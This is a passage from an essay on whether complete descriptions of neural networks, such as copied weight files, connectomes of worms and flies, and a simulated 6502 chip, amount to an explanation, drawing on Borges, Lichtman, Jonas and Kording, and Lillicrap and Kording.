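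The remark fits poorly with their account of abstraction, which Podnieks also quotes. They wrote that abstraction consists in replacing part of the universe with a model of similar but simpler structure. A cat is no simpler than itself, so their best material model involves no abstraction. They ended by arguing that, because the human mind is finite, science can understand the universe only through partial models.

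But a second cat is useful to a physiologist, who can operate on it and leave the first one alone. A second copy of a network is even more useful, because it costs almost nothing to make, matches the original exactly, and lets a researcher undo any damage. The researcher might remove one unit from the copy, give both versions the same 10,000 sentences, and see where their outputs differ, then restore the unit and remove another. A paper map, however large, doesn't allow this kind of experiment, because erasing a bridge on it does not cause a traffic jam in the next town. A network file is more like a working duplicate of the country, with traffic, in which planners could demolish bridges and put them back.

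A copied network is also complete in a way that no map can be. Peters recalls the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's question about the length of Britain's coast, which has no single answer because a shorter measuring stick follows more of the inlets and gives a longer total. A map of the coast could therefore always include more detail. A network is a finite list of numbers, each with a finite number of digits, so copying its file reproduces it with the completeness that Borges's cartographers sought in their map.

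Someone who experiments on a perfect copy of a network still has to turn the results into an explanation, as was true of Bonini's reruns. Experiments on the copy are a very good way to find out what would happen if something changed, but finding out why takes a long series of them, and someone has to think of each one. Researchers who study a network by running it are already using the country as its own map, which Carroll's character says does "nearly" as well. They want another map for the questions that running the network leaves open.

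### Maps that zoom

UBC's page refers readers from Eco's essay to Google Earth and raises the question of how close we are to mapping an ever-changing geography. Google Earth also counts against the size premise, the assumption that a description as large as the network must be as hard to understand.

Suppose a digital map of the 500 km country stores one coloured dot for every square metre, or 250 billion dots. A screen with 1,000 dots along each side shows a million at a time, so displaying the whole map at full detail takes 250,000 screens. Nobody looks through them in order, because the map also stores coarser versions of itself. Each has half as many dots along each side as the one before, and therefore a quarter as many in all. The total size, as a multiple of the most detailed version, is at most

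1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 4/3

The overviews make the map about a third larger and far easier to use. The entire country fits on one screen at 500 m per dot. From there, a reader can reach a particular house by doubling the scale nine times (2⁹ = 512), viewing only ten of the map's roughly 333,000 screens. The longer description is easier to use here, so difficulty does not always grow with size.

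Zooming out, though, relies on a property of land that networks may lack. Neighbouring square metres usually belong to the same field, so a blurred picture of a field still looks like a field. Averaging neighbouring numbers in a file of weights doesn't produce a similar overview. In a simple layered network, an engineer can reorder the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing any output, so a unit's place in the list doesn't indicate its function. Before anyone could make an overview of a network, they would have to discover which of its parts belong together. Olah's comparison of features to a structured database assumes that features can provide this grouping.

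The number of screens a reader needs also depends on what they want to find. Finding a hospital takes ten. Checking whether there is an open mine shaft anywhere in the country takes all 250,000 detailed screens, because a shaft a metre wide doesn't show up on the overviews. At ten seconds a screen, that is about 87 eight-hour days. A small team could manage it, and a program that recognised mine shafts could do it much faster. Safety researchers mostly have questions that require this second kind of search, and theirs are harder to answer because parts that look harmless can combine into a dangerous computation. Their search may not be hopeless, but we can't judge its difficulty by how easy it is to find a hospital.

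### Must an explanation contain less than the model?

Borges's map has become a stock example in debates about complete descriptions. Neuroscientists have a version about maps of the brain, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim apply the story to language models. One of the more ambitious uses is in Demichelis's *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024), an article about "black box" algorithms, whose results nobody can easily explain.

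Demichelis starts from Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory, then uses Borges to argue for the stronger claim that an explanatory model *must not* be the original model. A map is useful because it summarises, so it must contain less information than the land. An explanation of an AI system must likewise contain less information than the system, even if the system itself is unambiguous. Demichelis quotes the designers of LIME, a tool that estimates which parts of an input mattered most to a result. They thought it unreasonable to expect any user to follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. Demichelis concludes that complete transparency is almost certainly unattainable and that we have to rely on partial interpretations, which are still worth having and which the law sometimes requires.

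It does follow that someone who asks how a network works and receives a second copy of it has not received an explanation. But the claim about information goes too far. An annotated edition of Dante contains the whole poem and much more, and most readers understand it better than the bare text. Demichelis could reply that only the notes explain anything, but in many editions the notes are longer than the verse. Demichelis could also reply, correctly, that a reader takes in only a little at a time, but this limits how much a page or screen should show at once, not how much the whole edition may contain.

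"Less information" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a description is shorter or that it omits something. The rule of multiplication is far shorter than a table of products and omits none of them. If a network is regular enough, an explanation of its outputs could likewise be brief and complete. Borges's cartographers can gain accuracy only by adding area, although a centre and a radius would describe a perfectly circular lake exactly at any scale. Borges assumes the no-shortcut premise, so his story cannot be evidence for it. People have to examine networks to find out whether they are regular enough to have short, complete explanations.

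Demichelis's other argument draws more on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein than on Borges. People learn words from examples, and no rule fully states how to apply them. Networks learn from examples too, so on this view it makes little sense to look for the rule a network uses to label a picture a cat. Wittgenstein may be right about speakers, but an ordinary image classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same picture every time. It follows a rule, and anyone with the network's file can print that rule out. The problem is that the rule is so long, and Demichelis gives no argument that a shorter one could not produce the same answers.

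## A worm's wiring diagram, a fly's brain and a microprocessor

Biology's closest equivalent to a one-to-one map is a connectome, a record of every neuron in a nervous system and of the synapses through which the neurons signal to one another. John White and colleagues published the first one in 1986, after a decade of work. It covered *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Skilled researchers traced the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). The map was part of a larger research programme on how genes shape a worm's wiring and how the wiring produces behaviour (Emmons, *The beginning of connectomics*, 2015).

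### Forty years with a map of the worm

The 1986 map was nearly complete, but *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports a major gap in the nerve cord that runs along the worm's belly, which some researchers had filled by assuming that a few neurons were typical of the rest. In 2019 Cook and colleagues published fuller maps of both adult sexes. These include the muscles and the gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells.

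Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, divided the worm's network into 10 communities of cells that correspond to broad categories of behaviour. He also found that the muscles of the body wall feed sensory information back into the network. *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator* (2018) describes a model of one repeating unit of the nerve cord, which the modellers used to look for the smallest circuit that could still drive crawling. Several of the unit's connections made little or no difference. In the real wiring, the modellers found all the key parts of one such circuit together in three places in the hermaphrodite worm. This makes a short explanation of crawling more plausible, though it doesn't prove that the worm crawls that way.

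Even so, Emmons says that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown and that the circuits behind its behaviour have not been fully described. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) write that a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour has been hard to achieve.

The worm's wiring diagram covers all 302 neurons but is not a complete description of how they work, so its limits don't show that a complete description would explain very little. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, which is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. The connectome does not directly show whether a connection excites or inhibits, and it leaves out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Recordings from living worms suggest that these omissions are serious. Shiu, Sterne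 and colleagues note in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) that anatomy alone poorly predicts how activity spreads through the worm's nervous system.

Worm researchers are in the position of someone who knows which units in an artificial network are connected but has to guess most of the weights. In the terms that Gelens and colleagues use for cells, they still have to determine the parameters before they can ask how those parameters produce the behaviour. The worm is therefore weak evidence for the objection, which concerns complete descriptions.

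### Lichtman's answer

Jeff Lichtman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, maps brain tissue in slices 30 nanometres thick. Grigori Guitchounts, who was finishing a doctorate down the hall, asked him whether a complete connectome would give us a full understanding of the brain, and Lichtman said no. Guitchounts reported the conversation in his January 2020 Nautilus essay, "An Existential Crisis in Neuroscience".

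Lichtman reasoned that we normally say we understand something when we can hold it in our heads and explain it in words. Nobody understands New York City that way, however much data they have, because too much is going on at once. Words come one after another, so he thought language was the wrong tool for a million simultaneous events. He suggested that neuroscientists aim to describe the brain rather than understand it, as astronomers describe the sky with the Hubble telescope, and form hypotheses afterwards.

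The idea reminded Guitchounts of Borges's map and made him uncomfortable. He argued that people must already understand something about a subject to tell which details a description of it should leave out. In his own work, he had recorded 13 trillion numbers from the brains of rats, enough to fill 116 billion double-spaced pages, and had written up the results in fewer than two dozen. He could leave most of the detail out because he had asked narrow questions, such as whether neurons in the visual part of the brain do anything when the animal can't see.

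Lichtman's comparison with New York is convincing about the whole city but not about its parts. A water engineer can explain why the taps work, and a transport planner can explain why the trains are late, although neither understands New York. The same could be true of a brain or a language model. Lichtman's "no" follows from a version of the completeness premise that requires one person to grasp everything at once, and most people who ask for an explanation want less than that.

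More recently, Lichtman has proposed changing the standard. He and Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, argue that evolution has filled nervous systems with accidents and makeshift repairs that are hard to reduce to a simple model. They suggest counting a circuit as understood when we can simulate its activity, predict what happens if we silence some of its neurons, and generate realistic wiring diagrams of the same kind. This definition may suit neuroscience, because the first two tests are demanding for a brain. But it can't answer the objection, because anyone with a copy of an artificial network can already pass those two tests perfectly without being able to explain how the network works.

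### From a fly's brain to fourteen neurons

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has far more neurons than the worm and can learn, navigate and court a mate. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presented the wiring of a whole female fly brain, after years of controversy over efforts to map brains in such detail. The version current at publication contains 139,255 neurons and 2,701,601 connections, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. A connection here is a pair of neurons with enough synapses between them to pass a threshold. The language model GPT-2 small has about 46 times as many weights as the fly's wiring diagram has connections.

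Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to produce the images, and checking the automatic tracing took an estimated 44 person-years. The map contains 166,691 neurons, which the team sorted into 11,691 types. If neurons of the same type do much the same job, this shortens the parts list by a factor of about 14, though the list is still very long. The map is also incomplete at the finest level, since only about 40 percent of the detected synaptic connections have both ends on a neuron that the team has checked.

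Shiu and colleagues used the female map to build a simulation. They gave every neuron a voltage, v, and an input, g, which change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts. In the first equation, the voltage moves towards its resting level plus the current input, and in the second, the input fades within a few milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Every neuron it connects to then receives an input of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, positive if the firing neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron usually needs several others to fire at nearly the same time, or one to fire repeatedly.

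The figure of 0.275 was the only number the researchers were free to adjust. The rest came from the map, earlier measurements and models, and software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. The simulation is crude. It treats all neurons as identical except for their connections and chemical signals, and none fires until something stimulates it.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest section. To find out how sugar leads to this movement, Shiu and colleagues proceeded in steps:

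1. They activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the simulated fly at up to 200 spikes a second. Of 127,400 neurons in the simulation, 455 responded at the highest rate.
2. They took the 200 that responded most and stimulated each one alone to see whether MN9 fired.
3. They activated the sugar-sensing neurons again while silencing each of the 200 in turn, and noted when MN9's firing fell by at least a fifth.

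Forty-seven neurons that responded to sugar could make MN9 fire, and 14 of these were also necessary by the test in step 3. The researchers had reduced a map too large for anyone to read in full to a list short enough to memorise. The result also depended on the connection strengths. With the real strengths, sugar activated MN9 in every run, but after the researchers shuffled them at random, it did so in only one run out of 100.

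They then tested the simulation's predictions on living flies, using light to switch on chosen types of neuron. Of 106 types, the simulation predicted that 11 would make the fly lift its proboscis, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. Across these and other experiments, 91 percent of 164 predictions matched what the researchers observed.

The 91 percent figure makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. Since 92 of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis, predicting "no effect" every time would have been right 87 percent of the time in that screen. Excluding that screen, the simulation's accuracy was 84 percent. Some of its individual successes are more impressive than either figure. Researchers had linked Ir94e neurons, a poorly understood group of taste neurons, to an attraction to low levels of salt. The simulation predicted that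 these neurons would discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions were correct.

The simulation also made a correct prediction about how flies clean their antennae. Two groups of sensory neurons trigger this behaviour, and both connect directly to the same neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated that neuron, although the direct connections alone suggest that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the result. The simulation suggested that this happens because the second group also drives three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Shiu and colleagues had not yet tested this explanation in flies. It fits in a sentence, but they could hardly have found it without a map that included the three inhibitory neurons.

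The simulation missed four of the 14 neuron types that move the proboscis. One of them, Phantom, inhibits a neuron that inhibits others, but the simulated neurons are silent by default, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. Another, Usnea, seems to work through slower chemical signals that the simulation leaves out. For someone trying to rule out every route to a behaviour, the four misses matter more than the 91 percent figure. These particular misses would not arise with an artificial network, because a copy of its file is complete.

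Later work has used fly maps in much the same way. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a 2025 simulation of the nerve cord by Pugliese and colleagues, which traced the rhythm of walking to a circuit of three neurons. The simulation predicted that an untested neuron would also make the legs move rhythmically. Experiments confirmed this, though the movements differed from walking. In another example, the map showed two kinds of visual neuron, each of which drives an inhibitory partner that suppresses the other kind. This circuit looks like a toggle switch, and experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on it. In 2026 researchers used the wiring to predict how commands for flight open the fly's breathing holes, and confirmed the prediction.

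According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), the cells that control a part of the fly's body are influenced mainly by sensory cells in the same part. Longer circuits link these local loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. These two sentences describe something general about the entire nervous system, but nobody could use them to predict what a particular neuron will do.

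So a complete map can help us find short explanations, even if it explains little when read from beginning to end. Masullo and Tripodi (2016) make a more cautious claim in *Crawling towards a map of the brain*, that such maps do not explain by themselves but help us see what is likely, unlikely or impossible. The fly counts against the completeness premise because the three-neuron account of the walking rhythm is an explanation, even though it omits nearly everything else the fly does. We don't know how often this approach works, because a review of successful studies doesn't count the searches that found nothing. Even together, the short explanations found so far do not explain the whole fly.

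### Three video games on one chip

A microprocessor is a cleaner test, because it has no hidden chemistry and engineers know how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game console. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists could fix a radio using their own methods.

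Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected. Their simulation was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours and recorded every transistor while each game started up. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and lacked the controls.

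Engineers have a short explanation of how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors. Most computer science students learn this. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would produce a similar explanation.

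Jonas and Kording first damaged the chip, because neuroscientists learn about brain regions from what an animal can no longer do after an injury. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first picture.

| Effect of disabling a transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
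| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.) Some transistors were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, but they belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading for a neuroscientist to conclude that they are *Donkey Kong* transistors. Perhaps one game needs a certain operation while it starts up and the other two do not.

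The other methods had mixed results.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including one whose members store information | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not reveal how it computes |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong response to certain levels of brightness | None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting brightness |
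| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The simple interactions that produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differ from region to region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
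| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are true, such as that the chip has a clock and that the registers affect the accumulator. But someone who knew only these facts would be far from understanding the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. More data would probably not have helped much, since Jonas and Kording already had the complete wiring and could record everything.

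One can object that Jonas and Kording applied each method more or less by rote, whereas a good neuroscientist would follow up a strange result with a new experiment. They largely accept this. They describe their work as a check on the naive use of these methods, and say they would have learned more from damaging transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. So the study does not show that neuroscientists could never understand a microprocessor, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge this in their conclusion.

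Kyllmann and Keesey instead cite the study to argue that nobody could make meaningful progress on reverse-engineering a microprocessor without its wiring diagram. That seems right, since the simulation depended on the diagram. But Jonas and Kording had the diagram, and their analysis still did not explain how the microprocessor works.

### What a failed search is worth

The 6502 has a short explanation, but a reasonable set of methods failed to find it. So failing to find a short explanation of a system does not show that none exists. This matters for the no-shortcut premise because an obvious reason to believe it is that people have struggled to explain networks.

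A failed search may still be evidence. How strong it is depends on how often the same methods fail when there is something to find:

odds after the failure = odds before × (chance of failing if no short explanation exists ÷ chance of failing if one does)

If a network has no short explanation, the chance that the methods fail to find one is 1. Suppose we start out thinking that a network is equally likely to have a short explanation or not. If the methods miss 90 percent of short explanations, a failure raises the probability that there is none from 50 to only about 53 percent. If they miss 10 percent, a failure raises it to about 91 percent. We can estimate the miss rate only by trying the methods on systems we already understand, as Jonas and Kording recommend. Several failures are stronger evidence than one, but not much stronger if the methods all fail for the same reason.

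However, the chip gives us no reason to think the no-shortcut premise is false. A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, and people who design something together tend to divide it into parts with clear jobs. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise a brain as it does a microprocessor. Nobody knows this about trained networks either, since ordinary training is designed only to reduce errors.

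Even the engineers' explanation has limits. The manual for the 6502 defines 151 of the 256 codes that an instruction can begin with. The chip still does something when it receives one of the other 105, and programmers worked out what by experiment. The manual's short explanation is practically complete for ordinary programs, but understanding the undefined codes requires examining the circuits. A safety researcher would want to know whether a network also has inputs that trigger behavior outside its short explanation, and testing the explanation on ordinary inputs would not be enough to find out.

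In other respects the chip is a good model of an artificial network, since researchers can measure and change every part of either one. They also study networks with similar methods, such as removing a unit to see what breaks or plotting what makes it active, so they can make the same mistakes. A unit that a network needs for translating French may not be specific to French, just as the transistors were not specific to *Donkey Kong*, because it may do a small job that many other tasks also require.

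A neural network differs from the microprocessor in where its behaviour comes from. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program, and the chip could run any other program, so studying the transistors was unlikely to reveal the rules. A network's ability to translate French is in its weights, so it makes more sense to look for it there. Researchers also have more control over a network than Jonas and Kording had over the chip. They could only watch three existing games start up, whereas someone studying a language model can write two sentences that differ by one word and compare what happens inside the model. Researchers can also calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the output, which makes no sense for transistors that are either on or off.

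But Jonas and Kording could check their results against a correct answer, which nobody has for a trained network. If a method produces a simple account of how a network translates French, researchers have to test that account by experiment, since no designer can confirm it. Kording and Timothy Lillicrap later argued that there may also be no simple account to find.

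## Networks that play Go and name pictures: the argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording made their case in July 2019, when hardly anyone had tried to study the internal workings of a large language model. Their main examples were networks that play Go and networks that name the object in a photograph. Lillicrap, who complained that nobody understands such networks, had helped to build AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess.

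1. A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and people can understand those lines.
2. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold what it has learned about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. People cannot understand those.
3. To understand something, people need a compact description of it.
4. Some tasks have one. Three rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. Nobody knows of a compact description of good play in Go.
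5. A network inherits the complexity of the world it learned from, so a network that has mastered a complex task probably has no compact description either.
6. People should therefore try to understand how a network learns, rather than what it computes afterwards.

Lillicrap and Kording meant the advice for neuroscientists as much as for engineers. They conjectured that the rules a brain follows as it develops and learns may be far easier to understand than the finished brain.

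Step 3 is a stricter version of the size premise, since it rules out any long description, however well organised. Step 5 supports the no-shortcut premise better than pointing to failed searches does, because it gives a reason why the search should fail. But step 4 is only the claim that nobody *knows* of a compact description of Go. In the game of Nim, players take counters from heaps, and there is no limit to the number of possible positions. Yet Nim has a winning strategy that fits in a few lines of binary arithmetic, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. Before then, the same claim would have been true of Nim.

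### A million rules, most of them rare

Lillicrap and Kording also expected a network's knowledge to have a heavy tail. A few regularities come up all the time, and a great many others come up rarely but add up to a lot. A made-up example shows what this does to partial explanations. Suppose a network uses a million rules, and that the most important counts for 1, the next for 1/2, the next for 1/3 and so on. The first n rules then add up to

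1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

For all million rules the sum is about 14.39, and for the first 1,000 it is about 7.49, or 52 percent of the total.

| Rules explained | Share of the total | Length at ten rules a page |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 1 page |
| 1,000 | 52% | 100 pages |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1,000 pages |
| 237,000 | 90% | 23,700 pages |
| 866,000 | 99% | 86,600 pages |

Multiplying the number of rules by ten always adds about 16 percentage points of coverage. A 100-page booklet would therefore cover half of what the network does, which is useful to anyone who wants the general idea. Getting from 90 to 99 percent would take another 63,000 pages.

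The percentages measure how much of the total a reader has covered, but most questions are not about the total. Someone asking why the network confuses two breeds of dog needs only the rules that bear on those breeds, wherever they are in the list. The rule that matters most to a safety auditor might be number 900,000, which an explanation covering 90 percent would leave out.

### How heavy is the tail?

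The proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 are an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest a way to estimate them for language models. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, and that it picks up the most frequently used ones first. If every skill takes up about the same number of weights, a larger model has room for more skills, and the error it still makes comes from the skills it lacks. The rate at which error falls as models grow then shows how quickly the tail thins out. If the kth skill comes up in proportion to

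1 / k^(1+α)

then the avoidable error left after n skills is proportional to 1 / n^α. In a family of models called Pythia, they measured an α of about 0.083. The exponent for the skills should therefore be about 1.083, a little steeper than in the example above.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills directly. They took 10,000 words and word fragments that the smallest Pythia model had predicted confidently and correctly. For each one, they calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction, and they grouped the cases in which the same weights mattered. Many of the groups made sense. In one, for example, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, which they consider uncertain by at least 0.2.

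| Exponent | Where it comes from | Rules needed for 90% of the million-rule total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assumption above | 237,000 |
| 1.04 | Sizes of the groups, low end | 154,000 |
| 1.083 | How fast error falls with size | 83,000 |
| 1.24 | Sizes of the groups | 3,000 |
| 1.44 | Sizes of the groups, high end | 100 |

At ten rules a page, the direct measurement is compatible with an explanation of either ten pages or 15,000. The cut-off at a million skills is also a guess. With an exponent of 1.083 and no cut-off, reaching 90 percent would take more than 600 billion skills.

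There may also be no list of skills to write down. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was that everything a network learns comes in separate pieces, and they found that most predictions improve gradually as networks grow, as if each drew on several skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their model predicts the effect of a network's size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes that other theories explain the same trends from the geometry or the statistics of the data, without assuming skills.

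Image networks provide more direct evidence of a tail. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, giving each network a random 70 percent of the training pictures. For every picture, they compared the networks that had seen it with those that had not. If only the first group tends to label the picture correctly, the networks learned no rule from the other pictures that covers it, and the first group must have memorised its label. For about 32 percent of the pictures, the difference in accuracy between the two groups was at least 30 percentage points.

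Some of this memorising helped with new pictures. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test pictures, about 3 percent of the test set, for which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training pictures. For 1,298 of them, it depended on just one. The shortest explanation in such a case may be that the new picture looks like the old one, which supports the no-shortcut premise. But when they removed the memorised 32 percent from the training set, accuracy fell by only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when they removed a random 32 percent. The many pictures in the tail therefore account for rather little of the networks' success, and an explanation that ignored them might still cover most of what the networks get right.

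### The recipe needs the data

A trained network's weights depend on its training data as well as on Lillicrap and Kording's hundred lines of code. The same code produces a network that classifies moles if it is given photographs of skin, or birds if it is given photographs of birds. A full description of a network in terms of how it was trained therefore has to include the data.

For image networks, the training data are enormous. AlexNet, the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has 60 million weights, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition of the collection it learned from has 1,281,167 training pictures, according to ImageNet, and GluonCV's *Prepare the ImageNet dataset* gives the file size as 138 gigabytes, which is 575 times the size of the weights. AlexNet used shrunken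 copies of the pictures, but even a tenth of the data would be more than 50 times as large as the network. If understanding requires a compact description, the recipe with its data falls even further short of that requirement than the weights do.

Lillicrap and Kording could reply that an explanation doesn't need the particular photographs. "A million labelled pictures of everyday things" is a compact description, and another million pictures of the same kind would have produced a network about as good. This is true, but that description covers a family of networks, and the objection is about explaining one of them.

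A year later, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay agreed in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) that labels such as "face detector" are a woefully incomplete account of what an image network computes. But she doubted that the only alternative was to describe the network's architecture, training goal and learning procedure. She thought that more compact descriptions of the trained network itself probably exist. She cited evidence that networks can often work as well with only a fraction of their weights, and a study in which researchers could guess as many as 95 percent of the weights from the other 5 percent.

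Such findings count against the no-shortcut premise, but they don't bring us close to an explanation. At 500 weights to a page, AlexNet would fill 240 volumes of 500 pages. If 5 percent of its weights were enough to reconstruct the rest, that 5 percent would still fill 12 volumes with meaningless decimals. Lindsay is instead looking for properties that all good sets of weights share. When she wrote, the main thing anyone knew about those sets was that training can find them.

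Lindsay calls the dataset the one "undeniably non-compact" part of deep learning, and asks whether our account of vision must include all of ImageNet. A short list of statistics might do instead, and experiments have since made some progress towards one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe experiments in which networks learn simple statistics before complicated ones. Early in training, a language model's predictions reflect how common each word is, then which words follow which, and later which three-word sequences are common. For a while, then, a table of word counts can stand in for the training text, but nobody has such a table for a fully trained model.

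One can also argue that the network is itself the compact description. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) discusses AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's claim that a program that compresses data very well must have extracted the secrets hidden in it. Any program that predicts text can also compress it, so a language model is in effect a short version of the text it was trained on. On this view, Lillicrap and Kording's step 5 is backwards, because the complexity was in the data and the network has already compressed it, though into a form that people can't read.

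### A Go program with no data

The objection about data does not apply to AlphaZero, which used no human games. It started from the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. The rules, the learning program and the initial random numbers determine every weight, at least when the run is repeated on identical hardware. Together they form a description of the network that would fit in a small file, not counting the underlying software and hardware. The description is also completely faithful, since following it reproduces the network exactly. Taken literally, the no-shortcut premise is therefore false for one of Lillicrap and Kording's own examples.

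Yet this recipe does not explain why AlphaZero plays one move rather than another. To predict the network's move in a given position from the recipe, a reader would have to repeat the training, which ran for days on thousands of specialised chips. Bonini's program was short but hard to understand, and AlphaZero's recipe is a more extreme case. Compactness may be necessary for understanding, as in step 3, but it is not sufficient.

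AlphaZero also raises a problem for the idea that networks get their complexity from the world, because everything in Go follows from rules that fit on a page. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. By the standard measures, it learned almost nothing from its simple starting point, yet its networks are large and play better than any person. The researchers conclude that what there is to learn depends on how much computing the learner can do.

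Their clearest illustration is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and collide with other patterns. An observer with unlimited time could ignore gliders and work out every cell from the rules, but an observer with little time has to learn how gliders and other kinds of object behave and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues define a measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A network that has to choose a Go move in a fraction of a second is like the observer with little time. So step 5 may be correct that the trained network holds a great deal of structure, but that structure need not have been in the world's rules.

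### What knowing the recipe tells us

Gao and Ganguli also noted, four years before Lillicrap and Kording, that complete information about a network is not the same as understanding it. Their paper, *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (2015), borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which we understand a set of equations if we can say something about their solutions without solving them. Engineers, for example, can say a good deal about how water flows through a pipe without simulating the water.

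By this test, people understand the hundred lines only in part. Before training a model, they can predict its average error from its size and the amount of computing, and companies plan their training runs this way. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers rarely predict anything else about a model in advance. One of their open problems is how to choose the share of training pictures that show women so that an image generator draws women in each profession as often as they really work in it. Using the real share doesn't produce the right result, and no known training method does.

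The training recipe may also be poorly understood. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimists in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they call the present understanding of training "primitive" and say that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, since nothing about training is hidden and anyone can record every weight at every step. Lillicrap and Kording said the same of the trained network. Explaining the training instead of the network therefore means explaining another fully visible, poorly understood object, though one with a much shorter definition.

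Even with a good theory of training, we might not know what a particular network has learned. Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which networks that differed only in their random starting weights developed different internal mechanisms and behaved differently on unusual inputs. A theory that applies to every network the training process produces can be an advantage for a scientist, but someone deciding whether to release a particular network needs to know which mechanism that network has.

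Studying training can help with this too. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that tries to explain learning itself from research that compares a network at different stages of training to find out how the finished one works. Work on "selective" neurons is an example of the second kind. These units respond to a single category of picture, so they looked like a promising place to start an explanation. Researchers later found that they make networks perform worse, and then that they are left over from an early stage of training. Biderman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improves. The researchers changed when the representation developed and confirmed that it caused the improvement. Both results are about the inside of trained networks,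 and nobody could have reached either from the finished weights alone.

### Why not a temperature?

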